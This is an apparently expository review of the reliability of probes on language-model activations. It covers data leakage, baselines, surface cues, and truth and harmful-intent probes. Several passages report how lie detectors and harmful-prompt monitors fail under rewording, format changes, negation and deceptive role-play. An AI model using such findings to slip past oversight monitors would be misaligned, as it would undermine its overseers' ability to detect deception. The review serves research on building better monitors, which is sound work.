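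Choosing which layer to probe by using the test data can inflate the score, by an amount that varies between studies. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), probing the best of twelve layers gave an accuracy only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than probing a layer chosen on separate data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output only because the layer had been chosen using the test data.

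The remedy is to choose the layer on data that isn't used for the final score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this within each of 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. The most frequently chosen layer was picked in only 16 splits, so a claim that the information sits at one particular layer would have been fragile, even though the score was sound.

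### When test items are not really new

Holding items out does not help if near-copies of them stay in the training set. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) studies hallucination detectors on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. When the paper assigned questions to training and test at random, a nonlinear probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.904. When it kept all questions about a person on the same side, the AUROC was 0.765. The figures for Mistral were 0.867 and 0.681. (The two evaluations also differed in another respect, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.)

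Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text in the training set and the other in the test set, where the probe gave it the first text's label, which was the wrong label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, and rose to 56% when both texts in each pair were kept in the same set.

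Templates shared between training and test items can inflate a probe's score, but they don't always. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 for any of five models. Nobody can tell in advance whether shared templates will matter, so it makes sense to split by group whenever items share a person, a source text or a template. Confidence intervals also need to account for these groups. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of leakage inflated the results of an earlier paper, and it resamples whole questions because answers to the same question are not independent.

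A probe's score is hardest to interpret when the label belongs to a whole model. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the versions almost perfectly. But a control experiment showed that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace in the activations whatever the training data contain, and probes detected it with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The near-perfect score could not show whether this trace was separate from the honesty signal, but Zolfaghari's further analysis suggests that it largely is.

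Splitting the data by question does not remove such a fingerprint. To rule it out, a researcher needs several independently trained models for each label, with some held out entirely for testing. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) acknowledge this limit in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. Their probes identified secret words almost perfectly, but the training and test folds shared fine-tuned checkpoints.

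### The baseline can decide the result

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. Probes read the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything, and predicted which of the five ingredients the recipe would omit. The probes were trained on 900 dishes and tested on 100 others, for a total of 500 yes-or-no predictions.

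The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, but a probe has to beat 77.4% to show that it has any information about the particular dish. Someone who knows only how often recipes omit each ingredient can reach that figure. Recipes omitted heavy cream for 94% of the dishes and garlic for only 19%, so this person can always answer "omitted" for cream and "included" for garlic. Doing this for each ingredient gives accuracies of 81%, 73%, 94%, 72% and 67%, which average 77.4%. Always giving the most common answer over all 500 cases is right only 65.0% of the time, so comparing the probe with that baseline makes its gain look larger, at almost 19 points.

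| Accuracy (gain over 77.4%) | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77.4% (0.0) | 79.4% (+2.0) | 81.6% (+4.2) | 68.4% (−9.0) |
| Nonlinear probe | 77.4% (0.0) | 82.6% (+5.2) | 83.8% (+6.4) | 78.4% (+1.0) |

All eight probes beat 65.0%, but both probes at layer 8 had learned nothing beyond the ingredients' base rates. The best gain, 6.4 points, is 32 more correct predictions out of 500, and soy sauce and sugar account for 30 of them. Agarwal points out that the use of these two ingredients varies most between cuisines. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce with or without fine-tuning, so the probe may be detecting the cuisine rather than the constraint.

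The result also calls for caution because the 6.4 points are the best of eight results on the same 100 dishes, from a single training run. The 19% for garlic is hard to reconcile with Agarwal's report that, after ordinary fine-tuning, about 94% or more of recipes contained none of the five ingredients, so it is unclear how far the probed model followed the constraint. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time, better than any probe.

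### The minimum controls

Many papers now report a shuffled-label test, which is useful but easy to overinterpret. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including any spurious feature that correlated with them, so a probe that relied on such a feature would also fall to chance. The test therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* that its probes read correctness and "not spurious structure". *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier given only short character sequences from the text, which does test for one kind of shortcut.

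A score on a curated dataset needs at least these controls:

- The accuracy of the best guess without activations, worked out separately for each ingredient, topic or question type that the probe could recognise.
- The score of the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and of a simple classifier on the text alone.
- For a nonlinear probe, its selectivity or description length, with control labels attached to whatever it could memorise.
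- A test set that shares no people, source texts, templates or (where the label belongs to a model) checkpoints with the training set, and that played no part in choosing the layer or other settings.
- A confidence interval based on the number of independent groups, and a permutation test that repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

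## Could the probe be reading surface cues in the dataset?

Yes, and testing on held-out items from the same source will not reveal it. Suppose that 95% of the positive film reviews in a dataset end with an exclamation mark, and only 5% of the negative ones do. A probe that detects only the exclamation mark labels 95% of the reviews correctly. It gets the same score on held-out reviews because the punctuation follows the same pattern there. Its accuracy falls to 50% on reviews where exclamation marks are equally common in positive and negative reviews, and to 5% where the percentages are reversed.

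A real probe may also pick up the opinion. Suppose the activations contain an opinion signal that is right for 90% of reviews and errs independently of the punctuation. Logistic regression weights each signal by its log odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the exclamation mark and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for the opinion. When the two disagree, the probe follows the exclamation mark, so it gives the same answers as a probe that ignores the opinion.

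| Cue agrees with label | Accuracy, cue only | Accuracy, opinion only | Accuracy, both | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 95% of reviews | 95% | 90% | 95% | 0.99 |
| In 50% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
| In 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.09 |

A researcher would want the opinion-only probe, but it has the lowest accuracy on the original data. In the middle row, the probe that uses both opinion and punctuation is no more accurate than guessing, but its AUROC is 0.70 because the opinion signal still ranks the reviews within each punctuation group.

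In the example above, the cue improves the probe's accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a cue even when doing so doesn't improve accuracy. The proof covers max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. (Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough.) Suppose there are two positive reviews at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and two negative ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), where the first number is the opinion and the second is the cue. A probe that uses only the opinion classifies all four correctly, with the nearest reviews 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies all four correctly, but the nearest reviews are 1.41 units away. The max-margin probe therefore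 gives the cue as much weight as the opinion, although the cue agrees with the label only for the two reviews with weaker opinions.

### A probe for tests that detected their format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found something close to the 5% row in a real probe for "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Such probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from user chats, and benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered options. Devbunova trained one on Llama 3.1 8B, after matching the two sets for length, and it labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the chats. When a language model rewrote ordinary user requests in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of those as tests too. Rewriting the requests in academic prose had almost no effect, so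 the probe was responding to the layout, not to a formal tone.

Training on all four combinations of format and purpose cut that error to 7.2%. But the casual "test" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, and such lines need not contain any sign that they belong to a test. The new probe may simply have learned to recognise that benchmark's dialogues.

### The collapse of harmful-prompt probes

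Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harmful prompts have the same problem. They studied seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using at most 500 prompts from each of seven harmful and four harmless collections. Their main probe was a support vector machine that took the last token's activations from the last layer as input.

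When training and test prompts came from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which are collections of harmful prompts. They tested these probes on three collections not used in training: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table shows the share of prompts flagged as harmful for four of the 14 results, including the highest and lowest shares for HarmBench.

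| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy, in-distribution | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

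The choice of layer made little difference. On AdvBench, probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models flagged between 23% and 46% of the prompts.

### Was the threshold in the wrong place?

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so "accuracy" on them is recall, the share of harmful prompts the probe flags at one fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues do not report AUROC, the area under the curve of hits against false alarms, and it could be much better than these figures suggest. Each pair of flag rates gives only one point on that curve. For the Llama probe that flags 41.7% of AdvBench prompts and wrongly flags 14.0% of Dolly prompts, the area could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.92.

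A misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. If the probes still ranked nearly all harmful prompts above nearly all harmless ones, any threshold would produce either very few false alarms or very few misses, but most of these probes produced many of both. In 9 of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

Later work with broader training data helps to separate the two problems. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, and tested each dataset with a probe trained on the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes flagged 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench at the usual threshold of 0.5. The best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports a similar experiment on three models,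 with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 for HarmBench and about 0.98 for AdvBench. So a probe that misses more than half of HarmBench at the usual threshold may still rank its prompts above harmless ones fairly well. However, when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the Llama probe in the second paper caught only 24% of HarmBench.

Wang's probes seem to have had difficulty with AdvBench mainly because they were trained on so little other data. But Fomin's probes also benefited from having HarmBench in their training data when they were tested on AdvBench, and AdvBench when they were tested on HarmBench. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the two together fell from 71% to 45%. A held-out dataset may therefore not be very new to a probe if the training data includes a similar one.

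Fomin also found direct evidence that the prompts contained cues to their source dataset. A linear classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 89% of the time, and 11 of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to know the label. AUROC over all datasets was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the probe had not seen the test dataset. It is less clear whether source cues caused this gap, because removing the 14 features Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUROC of a related probe built on more interpretable features.

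### Keeping the form and removing the harm

To test more directly what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first tried naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often each word or short sequence of words appears in harmful and in harmless prompts. On in-distribution data these scored between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95. Wording alone is therefore nearly enough to tell harmful from harmless prompts in these datasets, so a probe's score of 98% is poor evidence that it detects anything deeper. This doesn't establish that the probes used the wording, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

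In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original collections flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probes flagged no more than 17% of the paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, the share fell from 79% to 4%.

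This is stronger evidence of reliance on form than the collapse on new datasets. HarmBench differs from the training data in topic, style and source, and a badly placed threshold may explain part of the probe's failure there. Here, the cleaned prompts and their paraphrases make the same harmless requests, and the probe and its threshold stay fixed. If GPT-4o followed its instructions, only the wording can explain why the probe's classifications changed.

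Some words can also set off the probes by themselves. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4o's edits. Some harm may have survived the cleaning, and the paraphrasing may have changed more than the form. They also report no results for paraphrased versions of the original, harmful prompts. If the probes had still flagged most of those, they would have been detecting harm as well as form. The Llama probe may have detected some harm, because it flagged nearly all of the original AdvBench prompts but only 79% of the cleaned ones.

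### Why this does not show that the model lacks a representation of harm

Harm and form went together in the probes' training data, so training did not favor tracking harm over tracking form. Another direction in the same activations might still track harm. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the probes. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every collection tested.

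The question itself may have prompted the model to work out the answer, so that result doesn't quite prove that the information was already there for the probe to find. David and Fomin found that such a request changes what a probe can recover. When they added a request to classify the prompt as malicious or benign, the AUROC of their Llama probe on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. A request to sort the prompt into unexplained classes called A and B raised the AUROC almost as much, to 0.90. They do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

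Better evidence comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained linear probes for harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B, using HarmBench and Alpaca. The two datasets differed in formatting, such as how often prompts ended with a bracket, so they removed those differences. They also added requests that contain a harmful prompt but ask for something innocent, such as its word count, so that alarming words no longer revealed the label. The probes were nearly perfect on new data, including AdvBench, harmless prompts that look toxic, and jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) that were absent from training.

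This result is nearly the opposite of Wang's, though both concern much the same property. The models and layers also differed, but the most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the DeepMind training data made several cues useless. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the model has a single concept of harmful intent or the probe combines many simpler ones. Either way, the probe could recover harmful intent on other kinds of data.

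### Language proficiency across collections of essays

Truth probes can go wrong on negated statements in a similar way, and the problem extends well beyond safety. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, wanted to know whether multilingual models represent how well a writer commands a foreign language. They used 6,049 texts by learners, from nine collections in seven languages, with ratings on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They trained five kinds of probe on seven models and scored them by quadratic weighted kappa:

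κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of texts with true level i and predicted level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if predictions and true levels were unrelated. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the true levels score about 0. An error of two levels is penalized four times as much as an error of one.

The probes averaged 0.587 on held-out texts from the same nine collections, and 0.379 when the test collection was left out of training. A baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes still beat this crude baseline, but they lost most of their advantage, which shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

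The probe probably relied on which collection each text came from. Only two of the 806 Italian texts are above level B1, while all but one of the 488 essays in one of the English collections are at B1 or higher. A probe can therefore predict the level fairly well from the essay topic or the language a text is written in, without any measure of writing quality, but this doesn't work on an unfamiliar collection.

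However, some of the drop may be due to differences in how the collections rated their texts rather than to the probes. One collection based its ratings on the course the learner was attending, and another on volunteers' comparisons of pairs of essays. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of those labels, which could partly explain why the baseline fell too.

### Neighbouring words as a cue to grammar

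In research on grammar, the surface cue can be the rest of the sentence. Researchers often give a probe one word's vector at a time, assuming that this prevents it from using information about the other words. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) tested this assumption by training small nonlinear probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector alone, with 8,282 possible answers. At BERT's best layers, the probes identified the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. At the input layer, where vectors do not yet reflect context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

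A probe that can recover a word's neighbours can work out much of the grammar by itself. After "the", "love" is a noun, and after "they" it is almost certainly a verb. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a rival explanation for high scores on grammar, the "context-only hypothesis", which holds that the probe uses only the identities of nearby words.

The usual baselines can't rule this out. Hewitt and Liang's random tags depend only on the word itself, so neighbouring words help a probe predict the real tags but not the random ones, and the hypothesis therefore predicts high selectivity. Context-free word vectors are no better, because they contain no information about neighbouring words. An untrained network does mix in that information, but it may be harder to extract than it is from the trained network.

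Probes tend to recover parts of speech best from lower layers and sentence structure best from middle ones, which some researchers take as a sign that models process language in stages. The hypothesis might also explain this pattern. In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours were easiest to recover at layers 2 and 3, and words two or three positions away were easiest to recover at layers 5 and 6.

Kunz and Kuhlmann did not show that any particular grammar probe works this way. Sentences in which grammar and proximity give different answers would test this better than additional ordinary text. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a probe that relied on the words next to "are" would pick "cabinet" as the subject of the verb.

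## Do probes trained on true and false statements detect truth?

In larger models, probes detect something close to truth in short factual statements if the probes' training data include negations. The usual datasets cannot show whether the probes are detecting truth or what most people believe. The probes also tend to fail when the statement comes early in a long conversation or when the model is playing a role.

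### True and false statements on six topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of them from tables. For example, they took the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from hydrogen's row, then made the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" by using a number from another row. ChatGPT wrote well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and the researchers dropped 48 of these statements that at least one of two annotators questioned.

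The probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which cities or elements appear in true statements. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. For Llama, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same classifier reached only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, a smaller and older model, so the probes did not rely only on cues that are easy to read from any encoding of the text.

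Azaria and Mitchell also tested the OPT probes on 245 statements that OPT itself had written. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Part of the problem was the threshold, since the probes classified about 70% of these statements as true when only 49% were. Using some of the statements to set a new threshold raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%.

### Negated statements

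The six topics contain hardly any negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30B and tested them on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range over three layers.

| Test statements | Probes trained on other topics, no added negations | Probes also trained on the affirmative versions and on negations from one other topic |
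|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set, so an accuracy of 37% is too low to be chance, and reversing every answer would give 63%. The probes had picked up a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. One candidate is how closely the things named in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

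Marks and Tegmark saw a pattern like this in Llama 2 13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negated versions separated along the opposite direction. In later layers, the two directions were first at right angles and then aligned. They suggest that the model first represents something like close association and later a more abstract concept that applies to both kinds of statement.

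### A general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes an explanation based on two directions. Along the general direction, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, the sides swap for negated statements. Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two.

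Suppose that activations have two numbers, one for each direction:

| Statement | True? | General | Polarity-sensitive | Score, trained on affirmatives | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | −1 | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | 1 | −2 | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

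A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It classifies both correctly by a wide margin but gets both negated statements wrong. If the training data include all four statements, the average true statement is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the direction becomes (2, 0) and the probe classifies all four correctly.

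The first probe does worse on negated statements when the polarity-sensitive signal is stronger relative to the general one. If the general signal has size a and the polarity-sensitive signal has size b, the probe's score for a true negated statement is 2a² − 2b². This is negative when b is larger than a, as in the table. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 1.5, and the probe classifies negated statements correctly even though its training data included none.

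The directions for affirmative and negated statements are nearly opposite when b is much larger than a, at right angles when the two are equal, and nearly aligned when a is much larger. The relative strength of the two signals could therefore explain why results differ between layers and models, and the change across the layers of Llama 2 13B fits this explanation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Marks and Tegmark likewise found better transfer in larger models.

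The account can also explain why adding some negated statements to the training data helped Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little. The probes they tested on negated facts had trained on 550 negated statements and about 16,000 others. If 3% of the training statements in the example above are negated, the direction is still about (2, 3.8), and a probe using it gets every negated statement wrong. This is only a rough comparison, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were nonlinear. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on the two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

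### How far do truth probes transfer?

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to test whether probes trained on one kind of statement work on another. Besides statements about cities, they used translations ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'") and number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), each with a set of negated or reversed statements. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the affirmative translations correctly. This held for logistic regression, difference of means, and a method that needs no labels.

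This transfer is impressive because the two datasets share neither a topic nor a template, but the probe could be detecting how probable the text is rather than whether it is true. Language models usually assign higher probability to true translations than to false ones. For the affirmative translations, the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.95, so a probe that detected only probable text would also do well on them.

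The negated statements are a better test because their truth correlates negatively with their probability, at −0.89 for translations and −0.63 for cities. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, but adding negated cities to the truth probes' training data improved their results on negated translations. The truth probes therefore detect more than the plausibility of the text.

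Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how far this moved the model's TRUE or FALSE answers about translations, with 0 for no effect and 1 for a complete reversal. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations in the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 for making false statements pass as true and 0.97 for the reverse, while the logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52.

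However, the difference-of-means direction from the likely and unlikely text, which contains no factual statements, scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark say they could not explain this result, but suggest that the high correlation between truth and probability in the translations may be responsible. I would not treat the truth directions' larger effects as proof that they represent only truth.

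### Searching for truth without labels

Supervised probes need statements that people can label, so they can't be trained directly on questions nobody can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

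For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they ran the model on the question with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and again with the answer "No" (x⁻). They subtracted the average "Yes" activations from every x⁺ and the average "No" activations from every x⁻, so that the probe would not simply detect the final word. They then trained a linear probe p to minimise the average of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

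The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, falls as the smaller probability approaches 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with the threshold set so that half the answers were positive, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, so no CCS score could fall below 50%.

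"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports an attempt to mislead models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, a probe trained without labels on the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is decent evidence that a correct answer can still be recovered from a model's activations when its output is wrong.

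The probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence that the loss identifies truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters, giving 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and are always confident. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

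Probes trained with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) can learn features other than truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to plain statements and their negations, the loss was low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation, even though CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this. It gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01, whether they were true or not.

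Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50%, while many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (As the researchers point out, they may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.)

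In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, even though she had not yet answered the question.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answer was still in the activations, but CCS found whatever feature was most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise explains that the normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, and that the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

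### Rewording, conversations and roles

Later work has tested supervised probes on statements changed in ways that don't affect whether they are true, with mixed results for rewording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on correct and incorrect answers, then tested them on answers to new questions, reworded only by adding an opening phrase such as "To be precise". The AUROC was 0.926, about 7% lower than without the added phrase, but this was a mild test of rewording.

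Zolfaghari reworded the questions more thoroughly, using synonyms, new sentence structures, or translation into another language and back. The direction had separated the "honest" and "dishonest" fine-tuned models with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, but on the reworded questions its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Synonyms lowered the AUROC about as much as back-translation did, which is odd if larger changes in wording should cause larger drops. Some other difference between the two tests may have contributed to the decline.

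*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a broader study of four model families and four datasets, concludes that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to text seen in training. A probe could correctly detect what a model represents as true and still misclassify a fact stated in unfamiliar words, because the model itself may not represent the fact as true in that wording.

A statement's position in a conversation seems to matter more consistently. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on isolated statements transferred quite well to short conversations ending in a lie, but very poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Azaria and Mitchell had anticipated this difficulty, noting that activations in a long response may reflect several statements, some true and some false. *How Context Shapes Truth*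 (2026) found that adding context generally increased the separation between the model's representations of true and false statements, and that context that conflicted with what the model had learned changed the geometry more than context that agreed with it.

Role-play creates much the same problem as negation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a game in which the model either cooperates with an ally or deceives. When it cooperates, the true answer is always the answer it is meant to give, so training a probe only on those cases cannot separate the two. In deceptive cases, the outputs of such probes followed the truth in middle layers and were inverted in later ones. A score below chance on deceptive answers therefore does not show that the model has lost information about the truth.

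von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses that three models gave while playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Some of them may have worked elsewhere by recognising the prompt that set up the role.

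More varied training data should help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that the diversity of the datasets mattered more than the number of examples. The polarity example suggests why, since another thousand affirmative statements would leave the direction at (2, 4), but a few well-chosen negated ones would start to move it. One direction may also not be enough. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 16 models, the best directions for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites.

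### Truth, what the model takes to be true, and what people commonly say

These three usually coincide in the datasets, because researchers choose uncontroversial statements that the model is likely to get right. They differ when the model is mistaken. A probe for what the model takes to be true should then give the wrong label, so some errors on difficult facts would be evidence that it is working.

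A probe that detected what most people believe would do well on a dataset like scientific facts, and would do better than a truth probe wherever the labels repeat a popular mistake. Levinstein and Herrmann point to "Humans have five senses", which is in that dataset and is not clearly true. They list several other properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, such as "true and easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners". Marks and Tegmark agree that their own datasets cannot separate truth from common belief.

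Azaria and Mitchell's OPT probe gave "Jennifer Aniston is an actress" a score of 0.9985, but gave "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", which hardly anyone would write, only 0.64. Familiarity may have raised the first score. But the probe was not simply measuring how often people write something, because it gave "The Earth is flat" 0.03 even though OPT assigned that sentence a relatively high probability.

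*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one theory of how truth directions arise. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false statements linearly, because this helped it predict what came next. A feature learned for this purpose could track what kind of text the model is reading as well as whether a particular statement is true, which would make the two harder to distinguish. This might partly explain why probes are less reliable when a model plays a conspiracy theorist.

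### When would an internal state count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for counting a model's internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a state that meets them.

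The accuracy condition requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Probes on simple statements meet this condition fairly well. But it is also the easiest condition to meet by accident, since a probe can be accurate by detecting any property that coincides with truth on the dataset.

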